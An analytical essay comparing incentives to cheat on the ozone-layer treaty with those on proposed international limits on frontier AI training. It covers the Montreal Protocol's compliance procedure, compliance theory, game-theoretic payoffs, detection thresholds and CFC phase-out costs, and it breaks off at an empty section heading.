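# Incentives to Cheat on an AI Treaty Compared with the Ozone Treaty

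## The ozone treaty's compliance procedure and the question it raises for AI

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states agreed to cut, and later end, their production and use of industrial chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. When a state breaks its terms, the other members usually consult with it, offer assistance and agree on a plan for its return to compliance. This approach is usually called facilitative or non-punitive. Several writers who want governments to restrain the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the Protocol as a precedent. Whether the precedent fits depends heavily on what a state stands to gain by cheating.

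### CFCs and the limits on them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and chemically stable, and manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, showed that CFCs are so stable that they do not break down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organisation of mostly rich economies, estimates that a 1 per cent loss of ozone lets through 1 to 2 per cent more of this radiation, causing more skin cancer and cataracts and poorer crops. A tonne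 of CFCs does the same damage wherever someone releases it, so no country could protect the ozone above it just by cutting its own emissions.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, scientists reported the discovery of the "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Negotiators finished the Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in 1989.

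The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used to fight fires. Developed countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and freeze halons from 1993. The treaty text in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) sets an interim CFC limit of 80 per cent of each party's 1986 level. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a state could not escape the limit by importing what it had stopped making.

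The parties then tightened the terms twice in five years. At London in 1990 they added ten more CFCs, to be cut 20 per cent by 1993, carbon tetrachloride, to be cut 85 per cent by 1995, and the solvent methyl chloroform, to be frozen from 1993. At Copenhagen in 1992 they replaced most of these cuts with complete phase-outs in developed countries, by the end of 1993 for halons and by the end of 1995 for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, apart from a few essential uses. They also froze hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many firms had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. Developing countries with low consumption got roughly ten more years to comply and help from a Multilateral Fund. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty gave all countries a reason to join.

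The ozone treaty moved quickly partly because, once the parties agree to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, the change binds all of them after six months without new ratification. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, gives the middle of this century as the expected date for the ozone layer's recovery.

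### The non-compliance procedure, step by step

The 1987 text contained almost nothing on how to handle breaches. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, recounts that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the talks, but delegates had neither the time nor the consensus to settle it, so they adopted a short article deferring the matter. A group of legal experts drafted an interim version, which the parties accepted in 1990. Norway and some others wanted something tougher, so the experts resumed work. The parties adopted the fuller version in 1992 through *Decision IV/5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and amended it in 1998.

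Under the amended text in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), one party to the treaty can start a case against another by sending a written complaint, with corroborating information, to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the other party, which then has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. The secretariat must pass the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint.

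The secretariat can also raise a matter itself if it notices a possible breach while preparing its regular report. It first asks the state for information. If the state does not answer within three months, or if diplomatic contact fails to resolve the matter, the secretariat informs the Committee and the full membership. Victor describes the secretariat as highly reluctant to use this power in the early years.

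Finally, a state can start the procedure by reporting itself. If it concludes that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts", it may write to the secretariat and explain why. Israel did this in 2025 after exceeding its limit for HCFCs, according to UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations*, and told the Committee it was working on a plan to return to compliance. Self-reporting makes sense for a government that expects help, but one that had broken the rules on purpose, for an advantage it meant to keep, would have little reason to do it.

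The Implementation Committee consists of ten parties, elected by the full membership for two-year terms with regard to geographical balance. It normally meets twice a year. It identifies the facts and likely causes of a breach and recommends a response, aiming for "an amicable solution", in the words of the text. It can gather information on a state's territory only if that state invites it. A party with a stake in a case may not help write the recommendations on it. The Committee also exchanges information with the body that runs the Multilateral Fund, so that a finding about what a country lacks can reach the people who pay for equipment and training.

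Victor describes the Committee's practice as pragmatic, aimed at finding ways to comply rather than assigning blame. The Committee could do little more than discuss a case, publicise it and make recommendations, so it directly influenced states only where they could fix the problem relatively easily. This assessment covers the years to 1995, when most of the work concerned missing data reports, so it does not show how the procedure performs in harder cases. But Victor's explanation for the procedure's mildness matters for any later treaty. The Protocol's commitments were strict, and some governments that doubted they could meet them did not want to face a powerful procedure if they failed.

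Decisions belong to the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all member states. It receives the Committee's report at least six weeks in advance and may call for steps to bring about full compliance, including help. UNEP's *Annex V* lists what those steps might be, under three heads:

- assistance, such as help with collecting data, technical advice, transfer of technology, money and training;
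- cautions;
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade, production, consumption, technology transfer and funding.

The list ends in a penalty, the loss of treaty rights. A state under that penalty could be cut off from other members' controlled chemicals or from the Fund's money, which is a real threat to a country that still runs its cold stores on CFCs. The list is only indicative, so the parties need not follow its order or reach the end. Even for states with a persistent pattern of non-compliance, UNEP's *Decision X/10* (1998) directs the Committee to weigh the progress a state has made and the help it has had. "Non-punitive" fairly describes how the procedure starts and its general spirit, but the parties are also entitled to impose penalties.

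### What an AI agreement would restrict

Recent proposals centre on computing power. Developers make an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. By the paper's estimate,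 training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the ban would stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of one that was already public in 2025.

The same draft would keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, inside monitored facilities. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation and would gradually weaken a limit on computing power alone. The first article in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, flatly prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement, a ceiling on training computation that the signatories raise in steps as conditions allow.

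Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Protocol and several arms treaties to show that states have restricted valuable technologies before and that the idea is not crazy, but warns that these precedents don't make an AI treaty easy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lists the Protocol among agreements that rivals reached on terms they could check. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology, goes further and looks to the ozone story for lessons in handling AI. Finke sees similarities with both arms and environmental treaties, because AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear or biological weapons, and restricting it would require the kind of short-term economic sacrifice that environmental rules demand.

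Other papers are more specific about why the Protocol succeeded. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits a clearly defined scope. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits a clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that addressed worries about who would pay. It also notes that AI moves faster and has more immediate competitive consequences. The condition about alternatives looks like the hardest to meet for AI. A refrigerator can keep food cold with a different chemical, but if a government wants the most capable AI in the world, a limit on capability would take away what it wants.

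### What a cheater gains

Economists describe the choice between obeying and cheating with four payoffs. For example, two café owners on the same street might agree to close on Sundays. Both live out of town, so neither can see whether the other keeps the agreement. If both close, each gets a free Sunday worth £300. If both open, they split the trade and take £200 each. If only one opens, that owner takes £400, partly from the other café's regulars, and losing those regulars reduces the value of the other owner's day off to £100.

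| Payoff | What happens | Busy street | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Both obey | £300 | £300 |
| T | This owner alone cheats, and the other does not respond | £400 | £250 |
| R | Both cheat | £200 | £120 |
| S | This owner alone obeys | £100 | £100 |

On the busy street, T > C > R > S, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better by opening, whatever the other does (£400 against £300 if the other closes, £200 against £100 if the other opens), yet both would prefer two closed cafés to two open ones. The temptation is T − C, here £100. Gan uses the same letters and order for two AI powers. C is the payoff from a mutual pause, and R is the payoff from an open race. T goes to a country that secretly advances while its rival stays paused, and S goes to that rival.

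On the quiet street a lone opener takes only £250, which is less than the free day is worth. C is therefore the best result, and an owner opens only from fear that the other will. This is a trust dilemma, which many textbooks call a stag hunt. If each owner could see the other's closed shutters, the problem would disappear. On the busy street seeing them would not help, because opening is worth £100 more to an owner than closing, whether or not the other café opens. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats restraint as rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That confidence is enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma something must also make cheating less rewarding.

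The fear about AI is that T might be far greater than C. Writers on the subject use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A related idea is the winner-take-all payoff, in which almost the whole prize goes to whoever is first. Such a payoff doesn't always bring dominance, since a patent race may leave the second firm with nothing but give the winner no power to rule over others. An AI race that led to dominance would have both features. A state that secretly kept making CFCs had no comparable prize to win. It could get cheap coolant and some sales, but it would suffer from a thinner ozone layer along with everyone else.

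The size of T is disputed, and it cannot be inferred just from the lead a cheater would gain. In Gan's worked example, a country that trails by six months can cheat during a pause and overtake its rival, but the rival still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. The breach is decisive in that example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because its holder can use it before the other side catches up. Scher argues that a superintelligence that did not share human aims would kill its makers along with everyone else, so a successful breach might be the worst outcome for the cheater too. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls the plausible advantage from defecting "tremendous" if such a system is possible and roughly in line with human values. A government convinced of the danger would put T low, while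 one that trusts its own engineers to keep control would put it very high, and a treaty would have to keep both in compliance.

The ozone treaty's compliance procedure relies on self-reporting, visits by invitation and the search for an amicable solution. It suits states that would rather comply but need help doing so. Could a procedure built for states with little to gain from cheating work for an AI treaty, where one breach might make a state dominant?

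## Compliance theory: how the gain from cheating sets the enforcement a treaty needs

In the 1990s, scholars of international law and politics argued over whether treaties need penalties to make states comply. Members of the managerial school held that states usually intend to keep their treaties and that penalties do little to make them comply. Members of the enforcement school replied that penalties look unnecessary only because most treaties require so little of states. Both schools used the ozone treaty as an example.

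### The managerial school

International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody seems to have evidence for this, and that it is hard to imagine what the evidence would look like. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Nor can anyone prove the rival claim that states break treaties whenever it suits them. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and give three reasons for it. Governments lack the staff to reassess every treaty, so officials mostly follow the existing rule. States need not sign treaties that go against their interests, and years of negotiation often change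 what governments think their interests are. Officials also feel bound by law, as most people do.

On this view, a breach usually has some cause other than a decision to cheat. Governments may read unclear wording differently in good faith. A government may also lack the means to comply, especially when the treaty aims to change what firms and households do, because the state must then pass laws, train inspectors and collect figures. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Economies also change slowly, and circumstances shift after signing, so a state that appears to be in breach one year may be on its way to compliance.

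Chayes and Chayes propose a remedy for each of these causes: better procedures for settling disputes over wording, money and technical advice for states that lack capacity, and more transparency. They think little of sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and may not work. Instead, they say, members should ask a state suspected of a breach to explain itself, and then examine the explanation. This process clears up honest mistakes. A deliberate cheat eventually runs out of excuses and must either comply or defy the treaty openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. One of their examples is a large radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. After years of American complaints, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout.

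Chayes and Chayes explain that the United States could be this patient because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. They expect treaties on national security to demand strict compliance. They allow for coercion in "egregious cases" and suspect that one flagrant breach by a major power could bring down a whole treaty. A secret American or Chinese training run that promised dominance would be such a breach. So even the leading managerial theorists did not recommend their ordinary methods for the case that most worries people about AI.

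### The reply: most treaties ask little

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states mostly comply with treaties and that penalties are rare, but argues that this does not show how states would behave under a more demanding treaty.

They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now hold 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with little time to practise will choose easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler, so her count doesn't measure the effect of the cuts. Governments likewise rarely spend years negotiating terms that they expect members to keep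 breaking, so a high rate of compliance may just mean that they picked easy terms.

Depth of cooperation, the counterpart of musical difficulty, is the extent to which a treaty makes states act differently than they would have without it. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe that alternative. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty's terms with the situation at signing or with the trend before it, but they call both estimates crude.

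By this standard many well-known agreements are shallow. States have complied with the treaties that restrict weapons in Antarctica, in outer space and on the seabed, but neither superpower had cost-effective plans for major weapons systems there when it signed. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on nuclear missiles and bombers, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues considered the ozone treaty shallow too, citing the economists Scott Barrett, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who doubted that it had changed much.

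Some arms treaties fit the argument badly. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later agreements on strategic arsenals required deep cuts but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that they have no easy answer, but suggest that the cuts look deep only in comparison with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That seems fair for the agreements of the early 1990s, but less so for the 1987 treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The reply is also risky, because a critic who can always revise the estimate of what would have happened without a treaty can call any successful treaty shallow.

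### A model of tariff cuts

Downs and colleagues show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties with a model of two countries that tax imports from each other. Without a treaty, each charges a 100 per cent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by raising its own again while the other's stays low. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the café owners on the busy street. The difference is that a country can choose any tariff, so a treaty can be more or less ambitious and a breach more or less flagrant.

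The game also repeats, so if one country cheats, the other can go back to a high tariff for a set number of periods, during which both lose the benefits of the treaty. The threat deters cheating if the cheating country would lose at least as much in those periods as it gained by cheating.

As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, which is what the punishment takes away. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and deeper cuts need longer punishments. At a cut of 37.19 per cent, only a threat never to cooperate again is enough, and no length of punishment can support a deeper cut.

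Even endless punishment has limited force because governments care less about later losses. Downs and colleagues assume that each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. At that rate, an endless run of equal losses starting next period weighs as much as 19 such losses today. A government would therefore gain from a breach that brought a one-time gain more than 19 times as large as the treaty's benefit per period, even if it lost that benefit for ever.

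The percentages depend on the assumed payoffs, so they don't carry over to other treaties. The relation between temptation and punishment is more general, and it looks worse for AI than for tariffs. A country that cheats on tariffs gains only until its partner responds, whereas a state that achieved dominance through AI might be able to prevent any response.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how much the cheat gains, and has little to do with fairness. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that a cheat can gain more than its victim loses, so a penalty that only compensated the victim would not deter it. If breaching an environmental treaty saves a state $20 million in clean-up costs, the other states must threaten a larger penalty than they would for a breach that saves $2 million.

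### Do deeper treaties have stronger penalties?

Downs and two colleagues looked for this pattern in fifty environmental treaties from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to responses such as "appropriate action". Ten named a specific sanction, a procedure for imposing one, fines, or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each treaty for enforcement and depth, judging depth from published accounts of how much members' behaviour had changed since the signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

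Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude". Its baseline is states' behaviour at signing, so it counts changes they would have made anyway. The Montreal Protocol would qualify as deep because its members' use of CFCs collapsed after 1987, although Downs and colleagues had called it shallow two years before that comment.

The correlation also doesn't show whether governments attach penalties to demanding treaties or penalties make treaties achieve more. Either would fit the enforcement school's theory. But governments might also add penalties to demanding treaties out of misplaced caution, and Downs admits that he cannot easily rule this out. A clean test would compare many demanding treaties that differed only in whether they had penalties, but states seldom leave penalties out of such treaties. He can point to individual exceptions, such as a long series of demanding but weakly enforced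 fishing agreements that members often broke.

Broader evidence partly supports both schools. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a synthesis of 224 studies, found exceptions only among treaties on trade and finance. It also found that enforcement was the only design choice that could make treaties on the environment, security and several other subjects more effective. However, the treaties that did work seem to have done so more by changing norms and habits than through long legal processes, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's account.

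### How prices and technology can replace penalties

Downs and colleagues concede that, in their judgement, changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A deep treaty can do without much enforcement if circumstances change so that states no longer gain from cheating.

Downs gives the ozone treaty as an example. Once DuPont and Allied Signal had acceptable substitutes for CFCs, they had good reason to lobby for the treaty. Similarly, European governments found it easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids in new wells once water-based ones existed. The ozone treaty's cuts looked drastic in 1985 but were a modest demand by the time states had to make them, so the treaty can still be called shallow.

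Downs and colleagues warn that nobody knows much about how to bring such changes about on purpose. Prices can also change in ways that encourage cheating, and they attribute strains in the nuclear non-proliferation regime to a fall in the relative cost of nuclear weapons. AI currently looks more like nuclear weapons than like CFCs in this respect, because cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of a secret training run. A treaty that was easy to keep at first could therefore become hard to keep even if its terms stayed the same.

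### Managerial answers and the case for combining the two

Managerial writers reply that international bodies rarely punish anyone. They add that retaliation in kind often hurts the innocent, which is why states can hardly respond to one polluter by polluting, and that one act of retaliation may provoke another.

Downs replies to the first point that a successful threat leaves little to punish, so rare penalties are consistent with both theories. He replies to the second that states can impose fines or break off talks on another subject. He takes the danger of escalation more seriously. States sometimes wrongly conclude that a partner has cheated, and retaliating against an innocent partner can start a cycle of escalating retaliation. He prefers to require stronger evidence before punishing and then to punish harder.

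Downs also questions the managerial account of why breaches happen. A government can blame unclear wording for a deliberate breach. An inspectorate may be weak because ministers never wanted a strong one. If states that fall short receive money, others may conclude that falling short is a less urgent problem. The ozone treaty's assistance carries this risk too, but the risk is small where recipients prefer the new equipment to the old.

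Both schools cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit because officials could not easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to almost 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check the new rule. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both were probably necessary, because a port cannot detain a ship for a violation its inspectors cannot see, and the tanks were expensive enough that inspection without penalties might have achieved little.

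*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) draws a similar conclusion from the European Union's record. EU officials begin with funding and guidance, move on to monitoring and legal proceedings, and can end with sanctions. Before the early 1990s they had no sanctions, and governments ignored a growing number of court judgments. Once the court could back its rulings with penalties, governments settled many of these cases, including one in which France had disregarded a judgment for eleven years. Tallberg interprets the ozone treaty the same way, arguing that assistance resolved most breaches and threats resolved a few persistent ones.

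However, governments may not want a procedure that ends in a credible penalty. Under the old world trade rules, a state that lost a case could veto the ruling against it. Downs suggests that politicians preferred weak penalties because they expected to want to break the rules themselves in a bad recession. Governments that doubted they could meet the ozone limits had much the same reason to prefer a mild procedure. An AI power would have it too if it was unsure whether it could accept staying behind its rivals.

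Downs proposes starting with a few states that will accept strict enforcement and admitting others later. Among the fifty treaties in his sample, he identified seven that began this way and fourteen that began with wide membership, soft commitments and no coercion. The typical strict treaty achieved significantly more, even after he allowed for the number of members, while nearly a third of the soft ones appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the strict treaties also grew by an average of 308 per cent. Seven is a small sample, and states probably form strict groups where they already agree, but the figures are still evidence against the idea that penalties must keep a treaty small.

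### How likely must detection be?

The chance of detection matters as well as the size of the penalty. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, argue that a high probability of discovery reduces the expected benefit of a breach and so deters "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". The calculation below, an original illustration with invented numbers, shows when this holds.

As before, a state's payoff is C if all states obey the treaty, T if it alone cheats, and R if they race. Let p be the chance that the other states detect the cheating, and let k be the cost of attempting it, such as hiding a factory or a data centre. The state pays k whether or not it is caught.

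Suppose first that the others simply return a caught cheat to compliance. It then receives C, as if it had obeyed, minus the cost of the attempt. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)T + pC − k, while obeying brings C. Obeying is at least as good when

(1 − p)(T − C) ≤ k

The left side is the temptation multiplied by the chance that cheating goes undetected. Detection alone can therefore deter cheating, as Chayes and Chayes argue, but only if it makes this product no larger than the cost of the attempt.

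Now suppose that a finding ends cooperation. A caught cheat receives R, the average payoff from cheating falls to (1 − p)T + pR − k, and obeying is at least as good when

p ≥ (T − C − k) / (T − R)

The table gives the lowest chance of detection that makes obeying pay, with C = 2.5, R = 1 and k = 0.05.

| Payoff from undetected cheating (T) | Temptation (T − C) | Detection needed if a caught cheat returns to compliance | Detection needed if a finding ends cooperation |
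|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.2 | 0.7 | 93% | 30% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 99.3% | 83% |

In the first row, trying to cheat costs at least as much as it would gain, so the treaty needs neither inspectors nor penalties. This is roughly how the enforcement school sees the ozone treaty.

In the second row, the temptation is moderate, little more than a quarter of what the state gets by obeying and far short of dominance. Yet the non-punitive rule needs detectors that miss no more than 7 breaches in 100, because a caught cheat ends up only 0.05 worse off than if it had obeyed, compared with 1.55 if the finding ends cooperation. A non-punitive procedure can therefore fail even when the temptation is moderate.

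With a T of 10, even a threat to end cooperation deters cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 83 per cent. If T were 100, the chance would have to be 98.4 per cent with that threat and 99.95 per cent under the non-punitive rule. When the gain from cheating is that large, losing the treaty is too small a loss to deter a cheat unless detection is almost certain, so the other parties would have to threaten something worse than an open race. Even with a T of 10, if the chance of detection were 50 per cent, a caught cheat would have to end up at −4.9, compared with 1 in an open race. The other parties could also raise k by making cheating harder to attempt. If the chance of detection were 90 per cent, the non-punitive rule would work for a T of 10 once k reached 0.75, fifteen times its value in the table. Controls on chip sales might help in this way even where they did not reveal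 a breach.

The calculation assumes that a state considers a single attempt to cheat, cares only about its average payoff and expects the others to keep obeying unless they detect something. It also assumes that nobody makes false accusations. False accusations would sometimes lead the rule that ends cooperation to destroy a treaty that everyone was keeping, but under the non-punitive rule an innocent state would face little more than an uncomfortable meeting. The threat to end cooperation must also be believable, even though carrying it out would reduce the punishing side's own payoff from C to R.

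The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a caught cheat keeps none of its gain. Officials can close an illegal CFC plant and seize its stock, but a trained AI model is a file that its makers can copy and hide, and the researchers keep what they learned in building it. If a caught cheat returns to compliance but keeps a share s of the temptation, even certain detection deters it only if s(T − C) ≤ k. With a T of 10, it could keep no more than one part in 150 of what it had hoped to gain, so inspectors would have to find and destroy nearly everything of value that the secret run had produced.

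## Cost estimates: giving up CFCs and restraining frontier AI

The enforcement school's reading of the ozone treaty rests on the claim that states gave up little by obeying it. Cost studies support that claim for the United States, but the evidence for other countries is less clear. The cost stayed low because firms found ways to refrigerate food and clean circuit boards without CFCs. It is hard to see what could keep the cost of restraining frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, similarly low.

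### What the United States expected to gain

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the ozone treaty's costs and benefits for Americans. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) tabulates the results in billions of 1985 dollars. The economist Scott Barrett uses the same figures in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

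| | No controls | Only the United States applies the limits | All parties apply the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The benefits came mainly from avoided illness. The EPA projected that without controls there would be more than 5 million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce the deaths to 200,000 and the cataract cases to 2 million. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which helped the EPA prevail over budget officials who opposed strict controls.

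Estimates that run to 2165 depend heavily on how economists value a life and how much they discount distant losses, and Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if no other country had joined, the limits would have cost Americans more than they gained only if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of more than 65.

In the notation of the café example, R is zero here, because nobody applies any limits. S, the result if the United States alone obeys, is 1,352, and C is 3,554. Unlike a café owner, the United States would have done far better by obeying alone than if nobody obeyed. The table has no figure for T, the result if the United States stayed out while everyone else obeyed. As a rough guide, suppose American cuts were worth the same 1,373 to Americans whatever other countries did. T would then be 3,575 − 1,373 = 2,202, and the temptation,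 T − C, would be −1,352. The United States would have gained by cheating only if other countries' cuts had wiped out more than 98 per cent of the value of American ones. On these figures the United States did better by obeying whatever the others did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma.

The United States still needed other countries to make cuts too. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty. American cuts alone would have done little more than delay the loss, because other countries, especially developing ones, would have produced a growing share of the chemicals.

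Those countries had weaker reasons to act. Sunstein adapts a 1997 Canadian study that puts the worldwide costs from 1987 to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at about $1.1 trillion. The benefits are roughly 5 times the costs, compared with 170 times in the American estimate, although the two studies cover different periods and value harm differently. Some governments could expect less than the average benefit because the skin cancers in question mainly threaten people with light skin.

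### Forecasts and actual prices

The EPA's $21 billion estimate was for the 1987 treaty, which only halved CFC use. Forecasts for the later complete phase-out were much higher. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, estimated that ending CFC production by 1996 would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years in American refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

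*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) checked some of the official forecasts against market prices. When a government limits the supply of a chemical, the price rises until the users who can switch most cheaply have done so. The price the remaining users pay is therefore a rough measure of the marginal cost, which is the cost of avoiding the last tonne. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most important ozone-depleting chemicals, and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, a year after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

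Sunstein writes that the ozone treaty cost less than expected because of innovation. Hammitt's results support this only for some of the chemicals, and only when costs are compared with the earlier forecasts. Regulators also can't assume that costs will be lower than estimated. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) reviewed 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the advance estimate was too high for 12 and too low for 6. Often the total cost was lower because the rule had cut emissions by less than planned, so part of the apparent saving came from achieving less.

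### How substitutes cut the cost, use by use

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) shows that substitutes for CFCs were not ready in 1987, contrary to many accounts. DuPont had stopped looking for most of them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, once negotiations were under way. That year, an industry alliance concluded that fully satisfactory substitutes would not be available in the foreseeable future.

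Aerosols were the easy case, because a spray can needs only something to push its contents out. After the 1974 warnings about CFCs, American shoppers cut their purchases of sprays by more than half, and DuPont introduced propellants without CFCs. When the United States banned CFCs in non-essential sprays in 1978, production for that use fell by nearly 95 per cent at little cost.

In 1988, soon after the treaty, companies including AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for the CFCs used in food-packaging foams and electronics solvents. The industry alliance had reached its gloomy conclusion two years earlier. Hammitt's figures suggest, however, that replacing the solvent CFC-113 cost a little more than forecasters had expected in 1986.

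Replacing CFCs was harder in refrigeration and air conditioning, because a cooling machine has to suit its coolant. Manufacturers could design new machines for new chemicals, but owners of old machines had to convert them or keep buying CFCs, which were growing scarce and expensive. Converting a car's air conditioner cost $200 to $800, and 90 per cent of American cars had one. Garages that refilled car air conditioners with smuggled CFCs could undercut their competitors and still make up to $2,000 a canister. Large industrial users mostly avoided smuggled CFCs, which often contained impurities that might ruin their equipment.

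People did cheat on the ozone rules where switching was expensive, as it was for car air conditioners. But those tempted to cheat were garages and smugglers. The American government lost tax revenue from the trade, so it had good reason to stop the smuggling. Under an AI treaty, the government itself might have the most to gain from a breach.

The treaty's design also helped keep costs down. According to the OECD, the limits applied to the five original CFCs as a group, weighted by the damage each does, so a country could replace the easiest ones first.

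Many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. DeSombre explains that firms were willing to develop them only because regulation guaranteed customers who could no longer choose the cheaper product. Taxes narrowed the price gap. The United States charged $1.37 a pound on CFC-11 from 1990 and $5.35 by 1995, and set rates for other chemicals according to the damage they did. By the mid-1990s, the tax had tripled the price of many of the taxed chemicals.

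Even a tenfold price rise was bearable, because the chemicals were a small part of what customers paid for. The OECD review reports that American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, while goods and services that depended on them were worth $28 billion. If every American user had switched at once to a chemical that cost five times as much, the extra $2 billion would have added about 7 per cent to the value of those goods and services. A chemical that cost ten times as much would have added about 16 per cent. These sums leave out the cost of new equipment, which could be large because Americans owned more than $128 billion worth of machines that relied on CFCs. A long schedule let owners replace many of these machines as they wore out.

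### Why the main producers stood to gain

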